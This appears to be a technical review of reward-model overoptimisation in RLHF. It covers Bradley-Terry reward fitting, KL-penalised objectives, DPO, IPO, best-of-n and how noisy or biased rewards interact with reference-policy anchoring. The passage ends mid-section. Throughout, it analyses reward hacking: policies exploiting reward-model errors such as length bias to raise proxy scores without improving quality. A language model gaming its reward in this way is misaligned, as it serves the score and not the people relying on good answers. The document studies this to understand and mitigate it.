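# Reward-model overoptimisation, and whether anchoring to a reference policy protects against noisy rewards

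## Learned rewards, reference policies and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score individual answers. Developers then train the language model to score well, or sample several answers from it and keep the one with the highest score. Because the score only approximates quality, optimising the score far enough can make the answers worse even as the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

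The usual precaution against overoptimisation is to keep the model close to the version it started from, called the reference policy. A policy here is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It is hard to say in general how much this helps when the reward scores are noisy, partly because researchers use both "noise" and "anchored to the reference" to mean several different things.

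### From comparisons to scores

Training normally begins with a pretrained model that developers fine-tune on human-written demonstrations. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Annotators then choose between two answers to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on the answers of 21 models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second reply.

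To turn such choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. So the model treats every comparison as the toss of a weighted coin, and expects the worse answer to win now and then. Given $N$ comparisons with winners $y_w$ and losers $y_l$, developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded outcomes most likely:

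$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

In practice $r$ is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The fitted $\hat r$ is called the proxy reward. The gold reward is the true quality of an answer, or whatever an experiment uses in its place.

The likelihood depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit. The absolute level of a score therefore carries no information, which limits what some anchoring methods can do.

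### Optimising against the score

The standard training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the new to the old probabilities, measured in nats. Developers have usually maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

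*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) emphasises variety. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty would therefore be useful even if rewards had no errors, so its wide use is weak evidence that it guards against them.

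The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In words, $\beta$ is the price of departure, the amount of reward that it takes to justify each nat of movement. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose scores differ by 1. At $\beta=1$ the better-scored answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other; at $\beta=0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

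Errors in the learned reward enter the same exponent as real quality. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.5, then at $\beta=0.1$ the error alone multiplies the answer's odds against a correctly scored rival by about 148. Raising $\beta$ shrinks that factor, but it shrinks the gains from real quality by the same rule.

Best-of-n gets by without any training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so $n$ sets the pressure. The literature usually gives its distance from the reference policy as

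$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ that is $2.77-0.94=1.84$ nats. It grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 6 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n=60{,}000$, the largest $n$ that Gao and colleagues tried.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound on the KL and can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the KL between the best-of-n policy and the model never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error mostly disappears for long free-text answers, because samples seldom repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, their bound limits the error at $n=16$ to less than 0.001 nats.

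KL divergence from the reference policy is a poor measure for comparing optimisation across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL of 5 nats means little unless one knows which method produced the policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also runs backwards. Solve it for the reward and the result is

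$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in a Bradley-Terry comparison. What remains is a loss that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

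The reference policy appears in the two denominators of the loss, and there is no penalty term. The loss falls when the winner's probability, relative to the reference policy, rises more than the loser's. Training also puts more weight on pairs that the current policy orders contrary to their labels. This is sensible with clean data, but it gives a mislabelled pair the most weight when the policy already orders that pair correctly.

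### A disappointing score and a falling one

People often run together two failures of a proxy reward. In the first, the proxy promises more than it delivers, yet quality still improves. Suppose that proxy reward equals gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy reward $s$ then has expected gold reward

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=s]=m+(s-m)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

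where $m$ is the average gold reward. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better. Half the apparent gain was luck, but a higher score still points to a better answer, at every level.

The second failure is overoptimisation proper, where gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments and concluded that independent, well-behaved noise could not fully explain it.

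The terms for what happens when a proxy is optimised have shifted between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the proxy barely tracks the goal among the very highest scorers, but further optimisation still improves the goal. If the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the result is the benign form, even when the two are correlated.

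With gold variance $a$, error variance $b$ and covariance $c$, they find that expected gold reward changes by $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$ for each unit of proxy reward. For a reward model that makes large errors and tends to overrate bad answers, with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the slope is $-0.25$. So quality can fall even without extremely large errors, if the covariance between error and gold reward is negative enough.

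In an experiment, a gap between proxy and gold reward does not prove overoptimisation. A method can close the gap by lowering the proxy reward without improving the answers.

### Noise on scores and noise on labels

Pointwise noise is an error in the score of a single answer. In the South African question, the correct reply might have a gold reward of 1.0 and the wrong one 0.2. If the reward model underrates the first by 0.1 and overrates the second by 1.0, the proxy rewards are 0.9 and 1.2, and best-of-2 returns the wrong answer, "Jacob Zuma". These errors are random in that they vary unpredictably from one answer to the next. But a reward model is normally deterministic, so scoring the same text again gives the same error, and averaging repeated scores does not help. Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one has a large error.

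Label noise enters earlier, in the comparisons, as when the participant clicks the wrong button and the dataset records that "Jacob Zuma" won. The simplest model flips each label with some probability $\epsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, puts $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. If every disagreement came from independent flips of otherwise unanimous judgements, those rates would imply an $\epsilon$ of 0.20 and 0.17. The true rate is probably lower, because under the Bradley-Terry model people can disagree about close pairs without anyone making a mistake.

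*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that bad labels can come from the language models and reward models that developers use as annotators, as well as from people. It argues that more data is unlikely to remove this kind of uncertainty.

Label noise is one cause of pointwise noise, since a reward model fitted to bad labels will misjudge some answers, but it is not the only cause. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large reward model took the place of the human labeller and always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner. The labels therefore contained no noise, yet overoptimisation still appeared. A method that corrects wrong labels may still leave the reward model's scores wrong.

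The terms "pairwise noise" and "pointwise noise" come from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which uses the second term differently. Its pairwise noise is label noise. Its pointwise noise is low-quality examples in the fine-tuning data used to produce the reference policy. In their experiments, Wu, Xie and colleagues added pointwise noise only at that stage and left the DPO comparisons unchanged. Their conclusion that DPO resists pointwise noise is therefore about a bad starting model, which is a different problem from random error in every answer's score.

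### Four meanings of "anchored to a reference"

An objective can refer to the reference policy in at least four ways, and some methods combine them.

- A distance penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reference policy, as in the KL-penalised objective.
- A log-ratio loss puts the reference policy's probabilities inside a DPO-type loss. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, for example, subtracts the reference model's log-scores from the policy's before comparing answers.
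- A reference-answer reward measures each score from the score of an answer that the starting model wrote. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) samples several such baseline answers per prompt and computes a penalty from their scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train on $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score.
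- A win-rate objective maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference policy, usually with a KL penalty as well.

The last two are closely related. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the modelled probability that an answer with reward $r$ beats a reference answer with reward $r_{\text{ref}}$, so averaging it over many reference answers estimates a win rate.

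These anchors may not protect equally well. Simply subtracting a baseline protects the least. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the optimal KL-penalised policy unchanged, so any protection must come from something else, such as steadier training or the flattening effect of $\sigma$. In best-of-n, even the flattening has no effect, because a strictly increasing function doesn't change which answer scores highest.

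The log-ratio loss can lose its grip altogether. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, point out that the policy that minimises the DPO loss on a finite dataset need not stay near the reference policy. One comparison is enough to see why. If $y_w$ beat $y_l$ the only time anyone asked, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios goes to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity policy optimisation (IPO), which comes from a win-rate objective, replaces the DPO loss with a squared one:

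$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. The gap now has a finite target, 5 at $\tau=0.1$, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. With DPO, then, the reference policy can appear in every term of the loss without constraining the trained policy.

Win rates can also mislead if the judge is unreliable. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $n=16$, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL. Both results measure wins with the same reward used to select the answers. If that reward is a noisy proxy, an error that raises an answer's score helps it win comparisons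 as well as get selected, so a policy with a 94% win rate under the proxy can have a much lower one among human readers.

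## The errors of Bradley-Terry reward models

Every protection against overoptimisation relies on assumptions about the reward model's errors, for instance that they are independent across answers, or that they are small for answers the reference policy often gives. How developers fit reward models makes some of these assumptions more plausible than others.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so a score of 2 on the question about South Africa's president and a score of 2 on a request for a poem don't indicate equal quality. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt. But a developer who discards every answer that scores below a fixed threshold, or standardises rewards across a batch of different prompts, is treating these arbitrary constants as differences in quality.

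Comparing answers to different prompts would tie the prompts' reward offsets together, leaving one free constant for the whole dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They also prove, for a broad class of reward distributions, that annotators would label a larger share of these pairs correctly than of same-prompt pairs, because the two answers tend to differ more in quality. However, people may not be able to sensibly compare answers as different as a poem and a fact about South Africa.

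The gaps between scores are also less reliable than they look. If one answer beats another in all 10 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is infinite, just as a single comparison can drive the gap in the DPO loss to infinity. Even with a true gap of 3, the better answer wins all 10 comparisons 62% of the time. Preference datasets make the problem worse because they usually contain each pair only once, so every winner is undefeated. The fitted scores stay finite only because answers share the same network weights and because developers regularise the network or stop training, so the overall scale of the scores partly reflects those choices.

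Large gaps are hard to measure even with repeated comparisons. If two answers meet $n$ times and the better one wins with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 grows quickly:

| True gap | Better answer wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 553 |
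| 5 | 99.3% | about 3,800 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 75,000 |

Sun and colleagues get the same factor for neural reward models. Their bound on the error in a reward difference contains $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 for evenly matched answers, 22 at a reward gap of 3 and 150 at a gap of 5. A lopsided comparison reliably shows which answer is better but gives very little information about the size of the reward difference. They conclude that annotators should compare answers that are fairly close in reward, which is in tension with their case for cross-prompt pairs.

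Optimisation shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answers, and the reward gaps between those answers and ordinary ones are the largest and the least precisely measured. When $\beta$ is small, even modest errors in these gaps have a large effect on the policy.

The small number of comparisons per answer is another reason to doubt that errors are independent. Bradley-Terry models work well for ranking chatbots on a public leaderboard, where each chatbot is compared many times. In an example from Sun and colleagues, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A preference dataset with $N$ answers typically has $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, so answers with similar features tend to have similar errors.

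Sun and colleagues prove that this prediction can succeed. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward is a smooth enough function of a known text embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), a well-trained network's reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But the guarantee for rewards covers only "a large subset of the embedding space", so errors could still be large in the rest of it.

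### The fit depends on which answers people compared

More data does not help if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model in the first place. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what the best-fitting reward then represents. Suppose a policy $\pi$ produces both answers in every comparison, and there are unlimited comparisons. The fitted reward $\hat r$ satisfies, for each answer $y$ that $\pi$ can produce,

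$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,P(y\succ y')=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)$$

In words, the fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against answers from $\pi$. It need not reproduce the result of any particular match.

One of their examples has three annotators and three answers. Each annotator has a consistent ranking. From best to worst, the first ranks the answers $y_3, y_1, y_2$, the second $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the third $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Across the group, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each two times in three, and no set of scores can represent this cycle.

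The fitted rewards depend on how often each answer is sampled, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same. If all three answers are equally common, each has an average win rate of one half, so all three get the same reward. If almost every sampled answer is $y_3$, the fit places $y_2$ about 0.69 above $y_3$ and $y_1$ about 0.69 below it. This implies that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 80% of the time, but two of the three annotators prefer $y_1$. If almost every sampled answer is $y_2$, the fit ranks $y_1$ above $y_3$, although most annotators prefer $y_3$.

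Cycles are an extreme case, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model have the same kind of effect. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted probabilities differ from the true preferences for at least one pair, changing how often the sampling policy produces each answer changes the fitted reward gaps. The theorem doesn't show how large the change is on real data. They propose instead a preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Its output wouldn't depend on the sampling policy if it were fitted perfectly, but they accept that it will with finite data.

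This result gives one reason to expect a reward model's errors to grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons among answers from the reference policy or similar models. Its predictions of how often an answer beats each of the answers it is commonly compared with may be wrong, but these errors offset one another in the answer's average win rate. As training changes the mix of answers, the errors stop offsetting, and the old scores no longer match even the average win rates among the new answers. Munos and colleagues point out that each new round of RLHF therefore requires a new reward model.

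Reward models can have large errors for a more basic reason, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The fit is good on average over the answers people compared, and rare answers get little weight in that average. Suppose the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.3. An answer with probability $p$ and error $e$ contributes $p\,e^2$ to the mean squared error, so its error can be as large as $0.3/\sqrt{p}$. That is 3 for an answer with a probability of 1%, and 300 for one with a probability of one in a million. The errors need not be this large, but a good average fit doesn't rule them out. If optimisation makes an answer with such a large error common, that error dominates the average under the new policy.

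This is probably the best argument for anchoring to a reference policy, and Munos and colleagues use a version of it to motivate their KL penalty. It conflicts with the simplest model of pointwise noise, in which each answer's error is drawn independently from the same distribution. The anchor is more useful if errors grow with distance from the reference policy than if they are equally large on average everywhere.

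### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured how well reward models judge unfamiliar answers. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained reward models from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models. They tested the reward models on familiar or new prompts, with answers from either the same 17 models or four others.

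New answer styles reduced agreement with the gold reward the most. For an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the rank correlation with the gold reward (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.705 on new prompts with familiar answer models and 0.587 when the answer models were new as well. This kind of failure is overfitting of the reward model and occurs before anyone optimises a policy, although Hong and colleagues call it over-optimisation.

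They trace it to the reward model's hidden state $h(x,y)$, the vector of activations that the network computes at the end of the text. The score is the product of that vector with a weight vector $W$:

$$r(x,y)=\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two. The length of $W$ stayed close to 1 during training. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the winner's lead grows, so training widened the gaps by changing the hidden states, and both the distance between winners' and losers' hidden states and its spread increased. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in the lengths $\lVert h\rVert$ is the main source of the overfitting.

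Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the squared average score of a training batch $\mathcal B$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2$$

The regularised reward models agreed best with the gold reward in all four tests. Hong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy separately against an ordinary reward model and a regularised one. In the second half of training, the gold reward stalled with the ordinary model but kept rising with the regularised one. The ordinary model had stopped improving the policy, though it had not yet caused the fall in gold reward that defines overoptimisation.

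A larger test used 8-billion-parameter reward models and RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs graded by difficulty. The hard pairs differ only subtly. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

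The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Other developers released the $\lambda=0$ checkpoint, so differences in training could explain part of its gap from the rest. But the same trade-off appears among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves.

The explanation is shakier than the results. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as holding back individual extreme scores. However, the square of a batch average pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, and a batch with one score of $+10$ and one of $-10$ incurs no penalty at all. Write $m$ for the average score of the two answers in a pair. Over random batches, the expected penalty works out as

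$$(\mathbb{E}\,m)^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{|\mathcal B|}$$

The penalty therefore acts on the overall level of each pair's scores, which same-prompt comparisons do not determine. It may improve the network indirectly, since the network computes both the level and the gaps between scores from the same hidden states.

A second result doesn't fit the norm explanation well. Hong and colleagues also tried dividing each reward gap by the size of the two rewards, which removes the effect of magnitude, but this did worse than the ordinary loss in every test. They infer that hidden-state length carries useful information and should be constrained only lightly. That may be right, but the experiments don't establish that variation in that length causes overfitting.

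### Fitting scores or fitting differences

Sometimes developers have numerical ratings for single answers and can choose whether to fit the ratings themselves or the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when the differences give better decisions. They assume that each prompt has at least two rated answers, that the ratings contain independent errors with mean zero, and that the true reward splits into two parts:

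$$r^*(x,y)=f^*(x,y)+b^*(x)$$

The fitted model can represent $f^*$. The other part, $b^*$, depends only on the prompt and can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, raters might be generous towards poems and strict about code.

Subtracting two ratings for the same prompt cancels $b^*$. When the developer chooses from a finite set of candidate reward functions, the error bound for directly fitting ratings includes a term for the part of the reward that no candidate can represent. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and it is absent from the bound for fitting differences. Lee and colleagues also construct a case where directly fitting ratings leads to worse choices with high probability, while fitting differences leads to the best choice with a probability that quickly approaches one as the number of prompts grows.

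For linear reward functions, neither fitting differences nor fitting rewards directly is always better. Taking differences discards information about absolute levels. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are alike in the relevant feature, their differences contain little signal, and direct fitting can do better as long as $b^*$ is small. In a simulation with 200 prompts, 8 answers per prompt and no prompt effect, direct fitting lost less reward in every run in which the sampled answers varied at all in that feature. When such variation was rare, adding a large enough prompt effect reversed the result.

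Lee and colleagues also tested the two methods on 1,000 prompts with up to 512 answers each, rated by three existing reward models in turn. They fitted linear scorers to a language model's hidden states and measured how much reward was lost by picking the top-scored answer instead of the highest-rated one. With 64 or more answers per prompt, fitting differences lost less reward than the other method under all three reward models. With 512 answers, the loss was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

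Few preference datasets come near 64 answers per prompt. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Hong and colleagues' first tests, has four. The theory also concerns squared errors on numerical differences, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work. So their results don't settle how developers should collect ordinary preference data. For pointwise noise, they suggest that pairing removes only the error that all the answers to a prompt share. The independent errors in the ratings remain in both bounds, and their contribution to each falls as the total number of ratings grows.

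### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it orders as the annotators did. The highest possible accuracy is usually well below 100%, because the annotators' labels are themselves partly random. Suppose the gold rewards of answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then the label matches the true order of two random answers about 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model can expect no more than that. (Sun and colleagues analyse this case and print 67.5%, but their own formula gives 72.5%.)

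Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for best-of-n, but KL-penalised training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

The most serious problem is that accuracy is an average over pairs, while optimisation selects for the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 answers to a prompt correctly, except that it gives the worst answer the highest score. It misorders only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The harm from this error grows with the strength of selection, because choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers drawn at random returns the worst answer only 1.6% of the time, but choosing the highest-scoring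 of all 1,000 always returns it.

The experiments of Hong and colleagues suggest the same. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed between 69.9% and 70.2% whatever the penalty. But among policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the one trained with the regularised model gave answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers. Accuracy on the hard pairs indicated this difference, while overall accuracy did not. This is only one comparison, though, and an automatic judge makes errors too.

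High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise hard. Accuracy is more informative when measured on answers unlike those in the training data, particularly high-scoring answers from an already optimised policy.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The errors closest to pointwise noise come from luck in the labels, such as which annotator saw a pair or which way a near-even choice went. Refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same source helps identify these errors, because they change, often in sign. Averaging many independently fitted models shrinks them. They still aren't fully independent across answers, because similar answers share features. Corrections for wrong labels address part of the errors from label luck.

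Other errors remain after refitting. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences, a new dataset from the same policy reproduces the same distortion. Length bias also remains. Hong and colleagues note that language models used as annotators often favour long answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices will reproduce that preference however many labels it gets. The 40% reduction in length, together with a higher win rate, suggests that the ordinary reward model had been rewarding length that the judge didn't prefer.

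The ordinary model got 47.8% on the hard pairs in RM-Bench. Random errors pull accuracy on a pair towards 50% but not below it, so the model may consistently prefer the wrong answer on some of these pairs, although the shortfall is small.

Consistent errors are more dangerous under reinforcement learning. A policy can exploit a lucky score on one answer only by giving that answer, or a very similar one, to the same prompt, whereas a bias towards length can be exploited on every prompt. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for each extra 100 words, a policy that writes 400 more words gains 2 points even on questions it has never seen, whether or not its answers improve. Averaging refitted reward models does not remove this gain.

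## Theory: what a KL penalty does with noisy scores

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate what reward errors do to it. Write the proxy reward as $r=g+e$, gold reward plus error. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(g(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\exp\!\big(e(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

### Shared errors and individual errors

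Suppose the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount $b$. Each answer's weight grows by a factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$, and so does $Z(x)$, the sum of the weights. The two factors cancel, so the shared error doesn't change the probability of any answer, however large $b$ is.

This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the optimum unchanged, even if the baseline is noisy. If every score for a prompt is measured relative to the score of one reference answer, any error in that answer's score shifts all the differences equally and cancels, but the errors in the other answers' scores remain the same size.

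An error $e$ on a single answer does not cancel, and multiplies that answer's odds relative to the rest by $\exp(e/\beta)$. If an answer would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 with all scores correct, overrating it by one point raises that probability to 0.07% at $\beta=0.5$, 1.5% at $\beta=0.2$ and 69% at $\beta=0.1$. A strong enough penalty can therefore limit the effect of an isolated error. With pointwise noise, though, every answer has an error, and the effect depends on how the errors add up.

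### Independent errors

Suppose that the errors are independent of quality, and group the answers to a prompt by gold reward. Within each group some answers are lucky and others unlucky. But the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$ is the same in every group, so it cancels just as a shared error does. The optimal policy then has exactly the spread of gold rewards that a perfect reward model would give at the same $\beta$. (This needs many answers at each level of quality, and an average factor that is finite.)

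Within each group, the noise shifts the policy towards answers that scored well by chance, which increases the KL divergence from the reference policy without improving anything.

The normal distribution gives simple formulas. Let gold reward have variance 1 under the reference policy, and let the error be independent with variance $s^2$. Then

$$\text{gold gain}=\frac{1}{\beta},\qquad \text{proxy gain}=\frac{1+s^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{1+s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

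With $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the proxy promises a gain of 4, quality rises by 2, and the policy ends up 4 nats from the reference policy. With a perfect reward model the same 4 nats would buy a gain of 2.83. More noise makes each nat less productive:

| Error standard deviation $s$ | Proxy gain at 4 nats | Gold gain at 4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 1.26 |
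| 3 | 8.94 | 0.89 |

Gold reward never falls here, however small $\beta$ becomes. The formulas stop applying at some point, since a policy can't move beyond putting all its probability on one answer, but even that extreme does no damage. With 1,000 equally likely answers and $s=1$, the highest-scoring answer has an expected proxy reward about 4.6 above average and an expected gold reward about 2.3 above average. Under this kind of noise, a stronger KL penalty therefore prevents no loss of quality and only reduces the gain.

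The exact solution also assumes that the policy can learn which individual answers got lucky scores, which a network trained on many prompts may be unable to do. If the network can only distinguish good answers from bad ones, then at $\beta=0.5$ it still gains 2 in gold reward, but its proxy gain is also 2 and its KL is only 2 nats. Best-of-n, however, always selects for luck because it ranks answers by their actual scores.

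### Regressional Goodhart

Gao and colleagues use the term "regressional Goodhart" for the shortfall of gold reward relative to proxy reward. Their identity for expected gold reward at a given proxy reward has a slope of $1/(1+s^2)$ in the example above. At $s=1$ the slope is one half, so the proxy reward of 4 corresponds to an expected gold reward of 2. They also show that the identity holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within narrow bounds, provided that gold reward is normal.

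Since noise of this kind cannot make gold reward fall, they attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Correlating the normal errors with quality does not make gold reward rise and then fall either. If gold reward has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then the optimal policy's gold gain is $(a+c)/\beta$. Gold reward therefore rises for as long as the policy can keep moving if $a+c$ is positive, and falls from the first step if it is negative, as in the earlier example with $a=1$ and $c=-1.5$. A rise followed by a fall requires an error that either has a more complicated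 relation to quality than a correlation or has unusually heavy tails.

### Errors whose size depends on quality

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) provides direct evidence for the first possibility. It reports scores from six highly ranked reward models on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

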